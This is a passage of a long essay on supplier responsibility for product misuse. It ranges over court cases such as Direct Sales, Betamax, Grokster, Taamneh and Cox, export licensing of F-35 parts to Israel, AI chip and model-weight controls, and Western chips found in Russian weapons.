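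The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. It said *Falcone* did not protect every seller who knows of a buyer's illegal plans, and it distinguished sugar, an ordinary article of trade, from morphine, a dangerous drug whose sale the law restricted. Huge orders, steep discounts and aggressive selling of sugar would at most arouse suspicion. The same practices with morphine could prove that the seller knew about the crime and meant to promote it, because discounts could do little to increase lawful demand. The Court added that a casual sale to a suspicious buyer might not amount to conspiracy, even if the product was morphine.

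The case shows how a supplier that knows some of its buyers will do harm can come to know that a particular buyer will. The Bureau had warned the company only that some of its customers were criminals, but Tate's orders showed that he was one of them. Microcontrollers are much more like sugar, since even a very large order may be innocent.

### Video recorders and file sharing

Copyright law has a different test, based on what a product can do. In 1984 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Sony was not liable for selling the Betamax, an early home video recorder that people used to copy television programmes. Borrowing a rule from patent law, the Court said that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

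The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the major sports leagues did not object to viewers recording their games. The children's television host Mr. Rogers liked the idea of families recording his show to watch together later. The majority in the case also held that recording a programme to watch later was lawful even without permission.

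The Betamax test is easy to apply but very generous to suppliers. Taken literally, it would protect a company whose customers mostly used its product unlawfully, as long as the product had some substantial lawful use. An appeals court applied it this way to Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed file-sharing software. Users mostly shared music and films illegally, but the software also had lawful uses.

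In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the Betamax case only prevented courts from inferring a bad intention from the product alone. A company that distributes a product with the aim of promoting its unlawful use, and shows this by what it says or does, is liable for what its users then do. The Court relied on three kinds of evidence. Both companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier music-sharing service that had shut down after lawsuits. Neither had tried to develop filters. Both earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The lack of filters would not have been enough on its own to make them liable.

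This is a sensible way to identify a supplier that wants its product misused. It misses one that would prefer lawful customers but does not bother to build a filter. That gap may be tolerable when the harm is lost royalties, but it is much harder to accept when lives are at risk.

### Knowing that some customers are criminals

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an Islamic State attack argued that social media companies had helped the group by letting its supporters recruit and raise money on their platforms. The companies allegedly knew this and failed to remove the accounts. The Supreme Court held that this did not amount to aiding the attack. The companies had treated Islamic State's supporters like their more than a billion other users, in a way the Court called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent."

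The Court treated the companies' indifference as a sign that they had not joined in. A moral critic could accept this and still object to the indifference. The companies did not want to help Islamic State, but they had considerable control over their own platforms, and the victims' real grievance was that the companies had not used it.

Two years later the Court applied the same reasoning to guns. Mexico had sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they helped rogue dealers supply drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reprints much of Justice Kagan's opinion for the Court. Kagan had little doubt that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. She also accepted that the manufacturers could plausibly do more to find the rogue dealers and cut off their supply. But an ordinary merchant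 that knows some buyers will misuse its goods is not liable for that misuse unless it does something more to promote the crime.

Mexico had not named the rogue dealers or identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, which sold to the dealers, and Mexico had given no reason to think the manufacturers paid attention to individual dealers. Mexico also pointed to guns with Spanish-language names and images from Mexican history, which it said appealed to the cartels. Kagan answered that they might also appeal to millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

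The microcontroller maker in the hypothetical strike, which also sold through distributors, would have almost the same defence. But it is strange for distance to count so strongly in a supplier's favour when the supplier chose its distributors and decided how much to ask them. In a 2011 patent case, the Court held that someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. But under that rule, which Ochoa also describes, a company that is merely careless about finding out does not count as knowing.

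The decision does not show that the gun manufacturers had taken enough care. A federal law shields them from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and to get around it, Mexico had to prove that they aided and abetted the illegal sales. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, negligence would not have been enough, and the Court had no reason to decide whether they had been negligent.

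#### The internet provider that had been told

By 2026 the Court was considering a case against a company that knew much more about its customers. In 2013 and 2014 Sony and other record labels sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices accusing its subscribers of sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-step policy that began with warnings and ended with closing the account. In those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

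In March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, said that a service provider is liable only if it intended customers to use the service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

Ochoa objects that this ignores the difference between a product and a service. Once Sony had sold a video recorder, it had no further dealings with the buyer and no way of knowing which buyers would break the law. Cox dealt with its subscribers month after month. Even if it knew nothing about a subscriber at first, it had to decide whether to keep serving that subscriber once the notices arrived.

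Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but for a narrower reason. Cox knew which connections had been used to infringe, but not who had used them. The infringer might be a teenager in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some accounts belonged to universities, hospitals and smaller internet companies, each with many users. In Sotomayor's view, Cox did not know enough about any particular infringers for a court to infer that it meant to help them infringe.

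Sotomayor's reason is more convincing. Cox knew more than a statistic about infringement, but it did not know which particular people were infringing, and cutting off a connection would have punished everyone who shared it. That is a good reason to send several warnings first, but it does not justify the majority's rule, which would apparently protect Cox even if a subscriber lived alone and had announced that she would keep infringing. Trademark law is stricter. Under a rule the Court set out in 1982, a manufacturer is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants in trademark cases to use the Cox decision to challenge that rule.

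The cloud company in the hypothetical case could not rely much on the Cox decision as a moral defense, because it could have cut off the intelligence unit alone. The possible harm was also far worse than unpaid royalties.

### Why generality should excuse anyone

Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, consider companies that excuse harms from generative AI by saying it is a general-purpose technology. They find the excuse puzzling because it is unclear why a product's other uses should outweigh its harmful ones. They still think the excuse is persuasive in some circumstances, and set out to explain which.

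Selling a general-purpose product is poor evidence that the seller intends any particular use of it. Someone who sells sugar probably just wants to sell sugar, whatever a few customers do with it. This is a good defence against the accusation that a supplier wanted to help criminals, but not against an accusation of carelessness, because careless people don't want the harm either.

Restrictions also do more damage when a product is general-purpose. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) compares a uniform restriction on a technology to a tax on its good uses. Strict rules for every sale of prescription narcotics do little damage, because narcotics have few good uses outside medicine. The same rules would do more damage if narcotics were also an important fuel or fertilizer. This is a strong argument against withdrawing microcontrollers from sale or requiring a licence for each one, but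 a weak argument against precautions aimed at suspicious buyers, which most customers would never notice.

Some suppliers argue instead that they cannot prevent misuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) cites computer scientist Ed Felten's phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the mistaken belief that a computer could do everything except harmful things. Nobody can use a toaster to design a biological weapon because it can do little except make toast. Computers and generative AI systems are useful because people can adapt them to many tasks, and no single method will reliably block the harmful ones in every setting.

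Simon Willison's Weblog (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard making a similar argument against holding AI developers liable. Howard wrote that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm, any more than the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor can. He added that if the creators of such tools were liable, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. Howard would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

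Howard is right that no developer can guarantee harmless use, but few people would blame a developer just for failing to guarantee it. The maker of the bolt cutters could not guarantee it either, but was still careless if it skipped a cheap check that would have halved the burglaries. The honest buyers' interests justified selling the cutters, but not skipping a check that would have cost those buyers 5 cents each. The reply that good uses do not cancel harmful ones is most convincing in cases like this.

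Howard's worry about small developers depends on the kind of liability. If developers had to pay for every misuse, however careful they had been, many small ones would probably give up. A duty of reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, is less demanding, because what is reasonable depends partly on what a precaution costs. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the common law of torts, which includes negligence, will largely govern frontier AI development until lawmakers do more to regulate it before harm occurs. Howard's worry still applies under negligence, because the cost of defending a lawsuit could ruin a small developer even if it eventually won.

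Regulating how a technology is used works best when its users are easy to find and inclined to obey. Regulators can revoke the licence of a hospital that ignores the rules, but they have no similar leverage over a criminal working at home. In the hypothetical strike, the user was part of the state that would have made the rules. Regulating what hospitals do with AI makes sense, but it leaves a large part of the problem for suppliers.

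Suppliers may also find it easy to believe that misuse is none of their business. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) summarizes a study by Widder and Dawn Nafus, based on interviews with 27 people who work on AI, from data labellers to developers of finished systems. Engineers build software in modules so that each person can use a component without knowing how it works inside. Widder and Nafus found that this also divides up the knowledge needed to judge a system's ethics, and so makes people feel less responsible for judging it. They think marketing and close attention to customers could help restore some of that responsibility. A company that studies its customers closely enough to sell to them has at least some of the information it would need to notice misuse.

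### Five features of software

Wolf and colleagues treat generality as only one of five features that affect how responsible developers are for what others do with their software. They adapt a method from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who represents the people and systems behind an outcome as a network. Responsibility passes back from the outcome to each agent that contributed, but stops at whatever the agents were given to work with.

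Wolf and colleagues think Floridi's method suits some software but not all. In the case of Cambridge Analytica, which misused Facebook's interface for sharing user data, the method would have taken the interface as given and left out the people who built it. They therefore add an earlier network, covering the software's development, so that responsibility can also pass back to the developers. The five features are a guide to when this network should be included.

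| Feature | Less responsibility for later uses | More responsibility for later uses |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Software that manages a computer's memory | Facebook's interface for sharing user data |
| Risk | A compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run | An AI program that rewrites its own code after release |
| Sensitivity of the data | A calculator app | Facial recognition |
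| Control over or knowledge of users | A hacking demonstration that a professor shows only to a cybersecurity class | The same demonstration on an open website |
| General or special purpose | A touch-screen driver | Facial recognition |

The features can conflict, and Wolf and colleagues do not rank them or offer them as a checklist. Software that manages a computer's memory handles all the sensitive data on the machine, but it normally treats every piece of data alike, so they consider its closeness to the hardware decisive. The microcontroller's supplier would have a good defense on the same grounds, and also because the microcontroller is general-purpose. The language model is general-purpose too, but its supplier could not clear itself on that ground alone, because the model is far from the hardware and was handling intercepted messages in a war.

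The fourth feature is the most surprising, because Wolf and colleagues say that more control over users, or more knowledge of them, can mean less responsibility. This makes sense for the professor, who has used that control to keep the demonstration away from criminals, but much less sense for a supplier that could control its customers and does not. Facebook, for example, could have found out more about its business partner Cambridge Analytica, and Wolf and colleagues themselves say that Facebook should have known it well.

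It would be better to distinguish having control over who buys a product from using that control. In another of the paper's examples, a company develops a device that sees through walls and sells it only to American police forces and the military. It then develops a second device that makes the first show people several metres from where they are, and plans to sell it to anyone. A criminal could use the second device to escape arrest, and police could shoot a bystander by mistake. The company restricted sales of the first device, so it knows how to restrict sales of the second, and choosing not to is a reason to blame it more.

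## Export licences as advance judgments about use

Companies need a government's permission, called an export licence, to send some goods out of the country. A court usually considers a sale after someone has suffered harm, when it can find out what the buyer did with the product. Licensing officials consider many of the same things, such as who the buyer is and how much the product would help, but they have to decide before the sale and can only estimate the harm.

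### One application from start to finish

In the invented strike, the microcontroller passed through a distributor and a reseller before it reached the drone's builder. Suppose instead that the builder, based outside the European Union, had ordered 50,000 chips directly from the maker, based inside it.

Officials first check whether the item is on a control list. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers conventional weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. Under Article 4, states must also control parts exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble those weapons. Loose microcontrollers do not fit that description. The chips on the EU's dual-use list mostly have unusual abilities, such as resisting radiation or working in extreme heat, so an ordinary microcontroller would not normally be on that list either. Most microcontrollers can therefore leave the EU without a licence,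 and no official examines the sale.

The EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, requires licences for some exports of unlisted goods. Under Article 4, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it that the goods may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence. Article 5 has a similar rule for products specially designed to monitor people covertly through their data, when the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A microcontroller is not designed for surveillance, so Article 5 would not cover it even if the maker knew that the buyer was a secret police force. But Article 9 allows a member state to require licences for other unlisted goods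 to protect public security or human rights. Suppose the maker's government has done this for drone components.

Officials next ask who the end user is. The builder might sign a statement that its only customer is the defence ministry, but the maker may know more than is in the statement. American law is unusually explicit about what sellers should notice. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, and officials can infer this awareness from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The Commerce Department also publishes a list of warning signs, including a customer who will not discuss the end use, an order that does not suit the customer's business, and a delivery address that belongs to a freight company. A seller that notices one must ask questions and, if doubts remain, hold back the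 sale or consult the department. It must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use.

This is a much higher standard than the one the U.S. Supreme Court applied to Cox, which could keep serving subscribers it had been warned about as long as it did not intend them to infringe. But an American exporter can generally believe what its customer says unless there is a warning sign.

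The stated end use also has to be plausible. In one Dutch decision, the ministers Sjoerdsma and Berendsen considered an application to export radars that detect drones. The application failed one of the licensing criteria because of past violations of the UN arms embargo on Libya. The ministers did not treat this as decisive, since those violations had not involved goods like radars and they found it believable that the buyer wanted the radars to guard civilian and military sites. This reasoning works well for a product with a narrow function, but it is much less reassuring for 50,000 microcontrollers, which would work equally well in a drone that looks for earthquake survivors or one that carries a bomb.

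Officials then have to judge the risk of serious violations. Different rules set different thresholds.

| Rule | When the government must refuse |
|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6(3) | It knows that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks on civilians |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | It finds an "overriding risk" of serious violations or other listed harms, after considering ways to reduce the risk |
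| British licensing criteria, Criterion 2(c) | It finds a "clear risk" that someone might use the items to seriously violate the laws of war, or to help others do so |

A newspaper had reported that the intelligence unit chose unlawful targets. That report could well show a clear risk, but it would not show that these chips would be used in an attack on civilians, so Article 6(3) would probably not apply even if the treaty covered the chips. A government can therefore conclude that a buyer is dangerous without concluding that it knows what the buyer will do.

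If the risk is too high, officials can look for ways to reduce it. Article 7 mentions confidence-building measures and programmes that the two countries develop together. The exporting government might make the builder promise not to supply the intelligence unit, and send inspectors to check. But inspectors cannot easily trace 50,000 chips once they are inside drones. Christensen notes in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that a state can call back troops or jets it sent to help rebels if the rebels start killing civilians, but it cannot call back weapons it has given them. It can stop sending more, and the ammunition will run out, but the weapons can be used for years. Christensen imagines weapons that suppliers could destroy remotely, which would solve the problem.

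It is often unclear who answers for a broken promise. The exporting country can prosecute a seller that lied on its application, but usually its only power over a foreign ministry is to refuse the next licence, and it may not do even that. E-International Relations' *(Dis)Arming the Responsibility of Western Arms Producers* gives the example of a letter in which the Biden administration demanded improvements to the humanitarian situation in Gaza. Israel met none of the letter's criteria, according to the article, and American arms kept arriving.

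### Fighter parts from a common pool

The F-35 is a fighter aircraft that eight partner countries produce and maintain together. They send components to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a shared stock called the Global Spares Pool. Britain is the second-largest contributor after the United States and the only supplier of many essential components. Israel buys the aircraft but is not a partner. Every new F-35 it receives contains British components, and the spare parts it takes from the pool may also be British.

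In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war in Gaza. The foreign secretary considered it "the only conclusion available to him" that there was a clear risk of serious violations. The government suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel. It continued to allow exports of F-35 components, except those it could identify as going to Israel. The defence secretary had advised that Britain could not stop its components reaching Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, and that even a brief disruption would have a profound effect on international peace and security.

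Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organization, challenged this exemption in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, but the High Court judges Males and Steyn (2025) refused permission for the case to proceed. Al-Haq argued that a government "has knowledge" under Article 6(3) if it should have known of the risk, while the government argued that only actual knowledge counts. Al-Haq also argued that Article 7 prohibits exports that will more likely than not lead to serious violations, while the government thought it could weigh that risk against the benefits to peace and security. The judges did not decide either question, because Parliament had not made the treaty part of British law and they held that such questions of defence and foreign policy were for ministers. They also held that ministers had openly made an exception to the licensing criteria and so had not misapplied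 them.

In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal. GLAN, a legal group that criticized the result, stresses in *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports* that the court ruled only that judges could not decide the matter, and did not find the exemption compatible with the laws of war. GLAN calls this an accountability gap.

One of the High Court's findings is closer to a moral argument. According to the appeal judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Dingemans, 2025), the High Court held that the grave risk to life in Gaza "is not created by the F-35 Carve Out" and that suspending the exports would not remove it. That may be a good reason to doubt that stopping the parts would have saved many people, but it does not show that the parts contributed nothing, because a component can help an aircraft fly without having caused the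 war.

The International Court of Justice rejected a similar excuse in a 2007 case about Serbia and the Bosnian genocide, which Males and Steyn quote. A state that could have tried to prevent genocide cannot defend itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded. Oddly, a state that ignored a serious risk of genocide has not broken this duty if no genocide takes place, but a licensing official who ignored the same risk would have made a bad decision whatever happened next.

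#### The Dutch case

The Netherlands had allowed exports of F-35 parts to several countries, including Israel, under a permanent licence from 2016. After the war in Gaza began, the minister reconsidered the licence and left it in place. Three organizations, led by Oxfam Novib, sued. In February 2024, according to De Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, an appeals court found a clear risk that Israel's F-35s might be used in serious violations, and ordered the government to stop the exports. The government's lawyers had argued that Israel could easily find the parts elsewhere, TRT World reports, which is a version of the inconsequence argument.

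The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned that decision in October 2025, holding that the minister rather than a court must assess the risk. But it gave the minister six weeks to reassess it and said that a minister who finds a clear risk may no longer allow the exports. The minister had no duty to reopen the licence, but had to apply the proper test once it was open. This gives ministers a reason not to reconsider licences, since they can then avoid admitting that a risk has become clear, just as a company can claim ignorance if it never reads complaints about a customer.

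In November 2025 the Dutch government kept Israel off the list of permitted destinations and promised another review within six months, according to its letter in *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. PAX, one of the organizations that had sued, celebrated the decision in *Crucial victory* and said that no Dutch F-35 parts had gone directly to Israel since February 2024.

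The word "directly" matters because the ban did not cover parts sent to other F-35 countries, as ministers explained the following month in answers recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister en de Staatssecretaris* (2025). Such a part may take years to end up in a finished aircraft, and nobody knows at the time of export who will fly it. When the end user is still unknown in a joint project with allies, Dutch officials therefore assess the country that receives the part, which is the United States if the part goes to an American factory.

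Britain and the Netherlands have different rules but reached similar results. A British minister who finds a clear risk may still make an exception, whereas a Dutch minister must stop the exports. Both countries stopped sending parts directly to Israel but kept sending them to partners that could pass them on.

#### Knowing the customer but not the part

The company that sold a million bolt cutters knew how many burglaries to expect but not which customers would commit them. Governments that license exports of F-35 parts know which customer worries them but not which parts that customer will receive. Their ignorance is a weaker excuse, because they have already identified the buyer and only need a way to keep the parts from it.

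Britain says it has no way to withhold parts from Israel alone. The High Court accepted that the agreement behind the programme did not allow Britain to order its partners to withhold them, and that there was no realistic prospect of persuading them all to agree. If so, the only alternative was to withdraw parts that many other air forces needed, and the consequences would have been serious enough that ministers could reasonably refuse. But Britain had agreed to these terms. A supplier that joins an arrangement in which it cannot exclude any customer is partly responsible for having no choice later, especially if it is the only source of an ejection seat and could have bargained for better terms.

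Prinsley (2026), in *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel*, reports that by late September 2026 Britain had suspended or refused more than 80 licences. Since 8 September, officials have also had to consider whether exports would support an occupation that the government now regards as unlawful. F-35 parts for the shared stock remain exempt. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the parliamentary foreign affairs committee, suggested marking the boxes to say that the parts must not go into aircraft for Israel, which she said the Dutch already did. Her claim does not match what Dutch ministers told parliament in December 2025. When asked whether countries that received Dutch parts should refrain from passing them on to Israel, they answered no.

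### Even oppressive states have enemies

The Dutch government relied partly on its duties to allies, but in February 2024 it also called the F-35 crucial to Israel's security against threats from Iran, Yemen, Syria and Lebanon (Government of the Netherlands, *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts*, 2024).

Christensen grounds this kind of argument in everyone's right to physical safety. States cannot protect that right without weapons, and some cannot make good enough weapons themselves, so banning the arms trade would leave their people exposed. But Christensen thinks the same right forbids selling arms to regimes that torture and kill their own citizens, because the seller becomes complicit in those crimes. The weapons make such a regime harder for its opponents to resist and for outsiders to restrain, and the regime learns from the sale that other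 countries will cooperate with it however it behaves.

Governments sometimes defend arming an unpleasant ally by saying it protects their own people from terrorism. Christensen replies that people have a right to adequate security, not to as much as possible. A rich mother in a safe neighbourhood need not hire a guard, even if one would make her child slightly safer. There are also limits on what a government may do to provide the security it does owe. A mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying child, even though one person would die either way. Christensen holds that at least some sales to torturers are impermissible for the same reason.

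In a later article, *Arming the Outlaws*, Christensen (2019) considers a harder argument about the safety of people living under such a regime. An oppressive or aggressive state can itself be unjustly attacked. Even if its rulers mainly want to stay in power, repelling the attackers can protect ordinary citizens. That protection might sometimes outweigh the presumption against arming such a state.

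This argument works best for goods that are useful for defence and little else, such as radars that detect drones. It is weaker for a fighter aircraft, which can both shoot down missiles and bomb cities. The Dutch appeals court tried to deal with this problem by attaching a condition. As the government told the Tweede Kamer (2024), the court had left room for a new licence if Israel faced a regional war and agreed not to use its F-35s in Gaza. The government was discussing this with Israel in the spring of 2024. Such a condition separates the defensive need from the feared misuse, though the exporter would still have to trust the buyer to keep its word.

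A government licensing the export of microcontrollers will find it hard to predict their use. The chip in an air-defence radar may be identical to the one in an attack drone, and a factory can move chips from one production line to another in an afternoon. A country's need to defend itself is a reason to let it buy chips, but it does not show where they will go. A government that wanted to help with defence alone would do better to sell the finished radar.

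### Advanced chips, model weights and rented computers

Unlike ordinary chips, the most advanced AI chips cannot always be exported freely. The United States introduced broad controls on their export to China in October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its policy for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Instead of presuming that it would refuse licence applications, it said it would consider them case by case, on conditions that included independent testing in the United States. The seller of a controlled chip needs a licence even if it has no reason to suspect the buyer, because the government has already judged that the chip's power and destination make the sale risky enough to examine.

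Governments have found it harder to decide what to do about model weights. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined by the computing used to train them. It exempted published weights. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The exemption for published weights made practical sense, since nobody can license the export of a file that is already on the open internet. But it was morally peculiar, because a developer that sent its model to one foreign customer would have had to explain who the customer was, while a developer that gave a similar model to everyone would not.

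Renting out computers raises a different difficulty, because the chips stay where they are. American export rules have generally treated remote access as a service rather than an export of the chip. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that a cloud company may still need a licence if it knows that a customer from China or certain other countries will use the chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

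Controls on moving chips or weights would not have applied to the analyst's request in the invented case, because neither the chips nor the model file moved. Yet the model's supplier could see what was happening much more easily than the chipmaker could. Export control developed around shipments, so officials can most easily examine suppliers when a product ships. It is less suited to a supplier that keeps the product and could judge its use every day.

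### What a licence does to the seller's blame

Arms companies often treat a licence as settling the moral question. E-International Relations argues that people tend to hold the state responsible because it regulates the trade, and to regard arms companies as "mere" producers. The companies encourage this by presenting themselves as partners in national security when that is flattering and as ordinary businesses when accused of wrongdoing.

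A licence sometimes shifts blame to the government. Officials may have secret intelligence and embassy reports about a foreign army that a maker of ejection seats can't get. If the maker tells officials everything it knows and they wrongly conclude that the buyer is safe, the mistake is mostly theirs. The maker of F-35 parts has a better excuse than most exporters, because the governments in the programme decide where the parts go.

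More often the government and the seller share the blame. A licence seldom obliges a company to sell, and the company may have learned things that officials did not, perhaps from an engineer who visited the customer's workshop. The government's reason for approving the sale also matters. Britain exempted the F-35 parts because of their importance to its allies, after finding a clear risk that Israel would misuse military equipment. A manufacturer may agree that the alliance is worth the risk, but it cannot cite the licence as evidence that the risk was small, because the government had already found that it was clear. Alwishewa (2024), in *Responsibilities to Prevent*, argues that for arms exports to conflict zones, the duty to prevent harm extends to all the main suppliers and not only to states. The thesis considers manufacturers, banks and the intermediaries who arrange sales.

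An export licence does not reduce the seller's blame if the seller deceived the officials or already knew what the buyer would do. On Hajdin's view of dangerous goods, a valid export permit would not have made Tesch any less guilty of supplying Zyklon B.

The microcontroller maker is in a different position again, because it probably never needed a licence in the original version of the strike. Leaving a product off a control list is a judgment about the product, and no official had considered this buyer. The maker therefore cannot pass the blame to someone who approved the sale. It has to defend its own choice of distributors and the questions it failed to ask them.

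Even a careful licence can become out of date. Britain changed its assessment of Israel within a few weeks in the summer of 2024, and Dutch ministers have no general duty to reconsider a licence when a war changes. A seller with a long-term licence may learn of a massacre the day before another shipment is ready. The shipment is still legal, but the officials who granted the licence were judging a different situation, and the seller is the one who can stop the shipment.

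## What hardware makers and cloud hosts can know and do after a sale

A seller can stop a shipment before it leaves the warehouse. Its options after that depend on the product, because a chip works without its maker but cloud storage needs the host to keep its computers running.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

In 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and pieces of military equipment, some captured by Ukraine and others fired by Russia. *Silicon Lifeline*, by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, traces the electronics inside to the United States, Japan, Taiwan and several European countries, among others. B4Ukraine's *To cut Russia's silicon lifeline, foreign tech companies must face stronger bans* reports that the team found at least 450 different kinds of foreign component, 317 of them American. Only about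 80 of the 450 were subject to export controls, according to the Institute of Export & International Trade's *Western parts found in Russian weapons in Ukraine*. Distributors could probably have sold most of the others abroad without seeking official permission.

In 2022, companies could still say that the Western parts found in Russian weapons dated from before the war. MacAskill (2022), in *Exclusive-Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts*, described the findings as evidence that Russia had acquired the technology in the years before it invaded. But according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), an attack drone downed near Kyiv contained American chips dated March 2026. The chips were about eight months old at most, so Russia could not have acquired them before the war.

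By August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 weapons systems, according to BlackSeaNews' *ГУР ідентифікувало вже понад 5,8 тисячі іноземних компонентів* (2026). The Ukrainians examined far more weapons than RUSI did in 2022, and they may have counted a part again each time it turned up in a different one, so the thirteenfold rise in the count does not mean that Russia's use of foreign parts grew as much. Counts for a single new weapon are more informative. Mukhina's *Russia’s new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (2026) reports that 52 of the 93 foreign parts in one missile were American.

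A maker's name on a chip does not show who sold it to Russia. Since 2022, many of the parts have arrived through traders in other countries, especially mainland China and Hong Kong. The maker may have lawfully sold the chip to a distributor, which then sold it to a reseller that lied about its destination.

### The lawsuits in Texas

In December 2025 Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks and their families filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics. One of the suits concerned an attack on a large children's hospital. Curriden's *Lawsuits* (2025) reported that, according to the plaintiffs, government agencies, investigators and journalists had warned the companies that Russia and Iran were getting their chips, and the companies had failed to screen their distributors properly. According to EMSNow's *Ukrainians sue US chip firms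 for powering Russian drones, missiles*, the plaintiffs thought the makers should have done more to track where chips ended up and to shut down suspicious sales channels. Intel replied that it had promptly stopped shipping to Russia and Belarus when the war began, and that it held its distributors to the same export rules.

The cases moved to federal court, where a judge combined them. In February 2026, according to The Texas Lawbook, Mikal Watts, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said they had learned that the US government had told three of the companies their practices broke export law. If Watts is right, those companies received a much more direct warning than a newspaper article, similar to the Bureau of Narcotics' warning to the morphine seller Direct Sales.

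At a hearing in May, Texas Instruments' lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, argued that the plaintiffs had to show that these companies' chips were in the missiles and had got there through misconduct. He said the plaintiffs' case was weaker because the weapons contained chips from many manufacturers. Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law ruled out a lawsuit under Texas law. Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how anyone could know what ordinary care required of a chip seller. Robert Julian, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, answered, "Expert testimony and common sense," according to Curriden (2026), in *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*.

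On 1 July 2026 Fitzwater ruled that federal law did not block the claims, but he dismissed them because the plaintiffs had failed to plead causation (Curriden, *Judge*, 2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that investigators found the companies' parts in the remains of the drones. But a negligence claim also requires that the carelessness caused the harm, and it is very hard to show that better screening would have kept a particular chip out of a particular drone.

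As with the bolt cutters, this difficulty protects a careless company in court, but the company is still careless. Melsheimer's point about the number of manufacturers is also much weaker as a moral defence than as a legal one, because if a missile needs chips from six companies to fly, all six contributed to the attack.

The plaintiffs' claim that the chips were "dangerous instrumentalities" was less convincing. Most of these products are more like sugar than morphine, and a company can owe a duty of care even if what it sells isn't dangerous in itself.

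In August 2026 another group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of networking equipment, in New York. They allege that its long-range wireless links were an important part of Russia's drone operations, according to TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*. Because the suit concerns one company's equipment, there may be less confusion over whose parts were involved, but the plaintiffs still have to connect that equipment to the attacks that hurt them.

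### What a chip maker can still do

Chips usually carry a part number and a code for the date or batch of manufacture. When investigators find a chip in a wreck, its maker can look up which distributors received that batch and ask them who bought it. If this leads to a reseller that cannot account for its stock, the maker can tell its distributors to stop supplying that reseller, and can drop any distributor that refuses. In 2022 Analog Devices said it had closed its business in Russia and told distributors to stop shipping there, according to HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022).

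Tracing a chip found in wreckage may not identify the buyer or stop further sales. One batch may go to many buyers, a reseller can reopen under a new name, and some chips are counterfeit or salvaged from old appliances. Even a perfect trace comes too late to stop the sale of that chip, or of others already in a Russian warehouse.

But a maker that sells chips every day also has to decide about future sales. The microcontroller maker in the hypothetical strike had seen press reports of its chips in earlier drones. It could have asked for the markings on those chips and perhaps cut off the reseller before the drone's builder placed its order. A distributor such as Mouser can do more, because it deals with buyers the maker never meets.

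Penalties give companies little reason to try harder. YAC News reports that the US Commerce Department fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia between January 2025 and November 2026, an average of less than $1 million each.

### Chips that could reveal where they are

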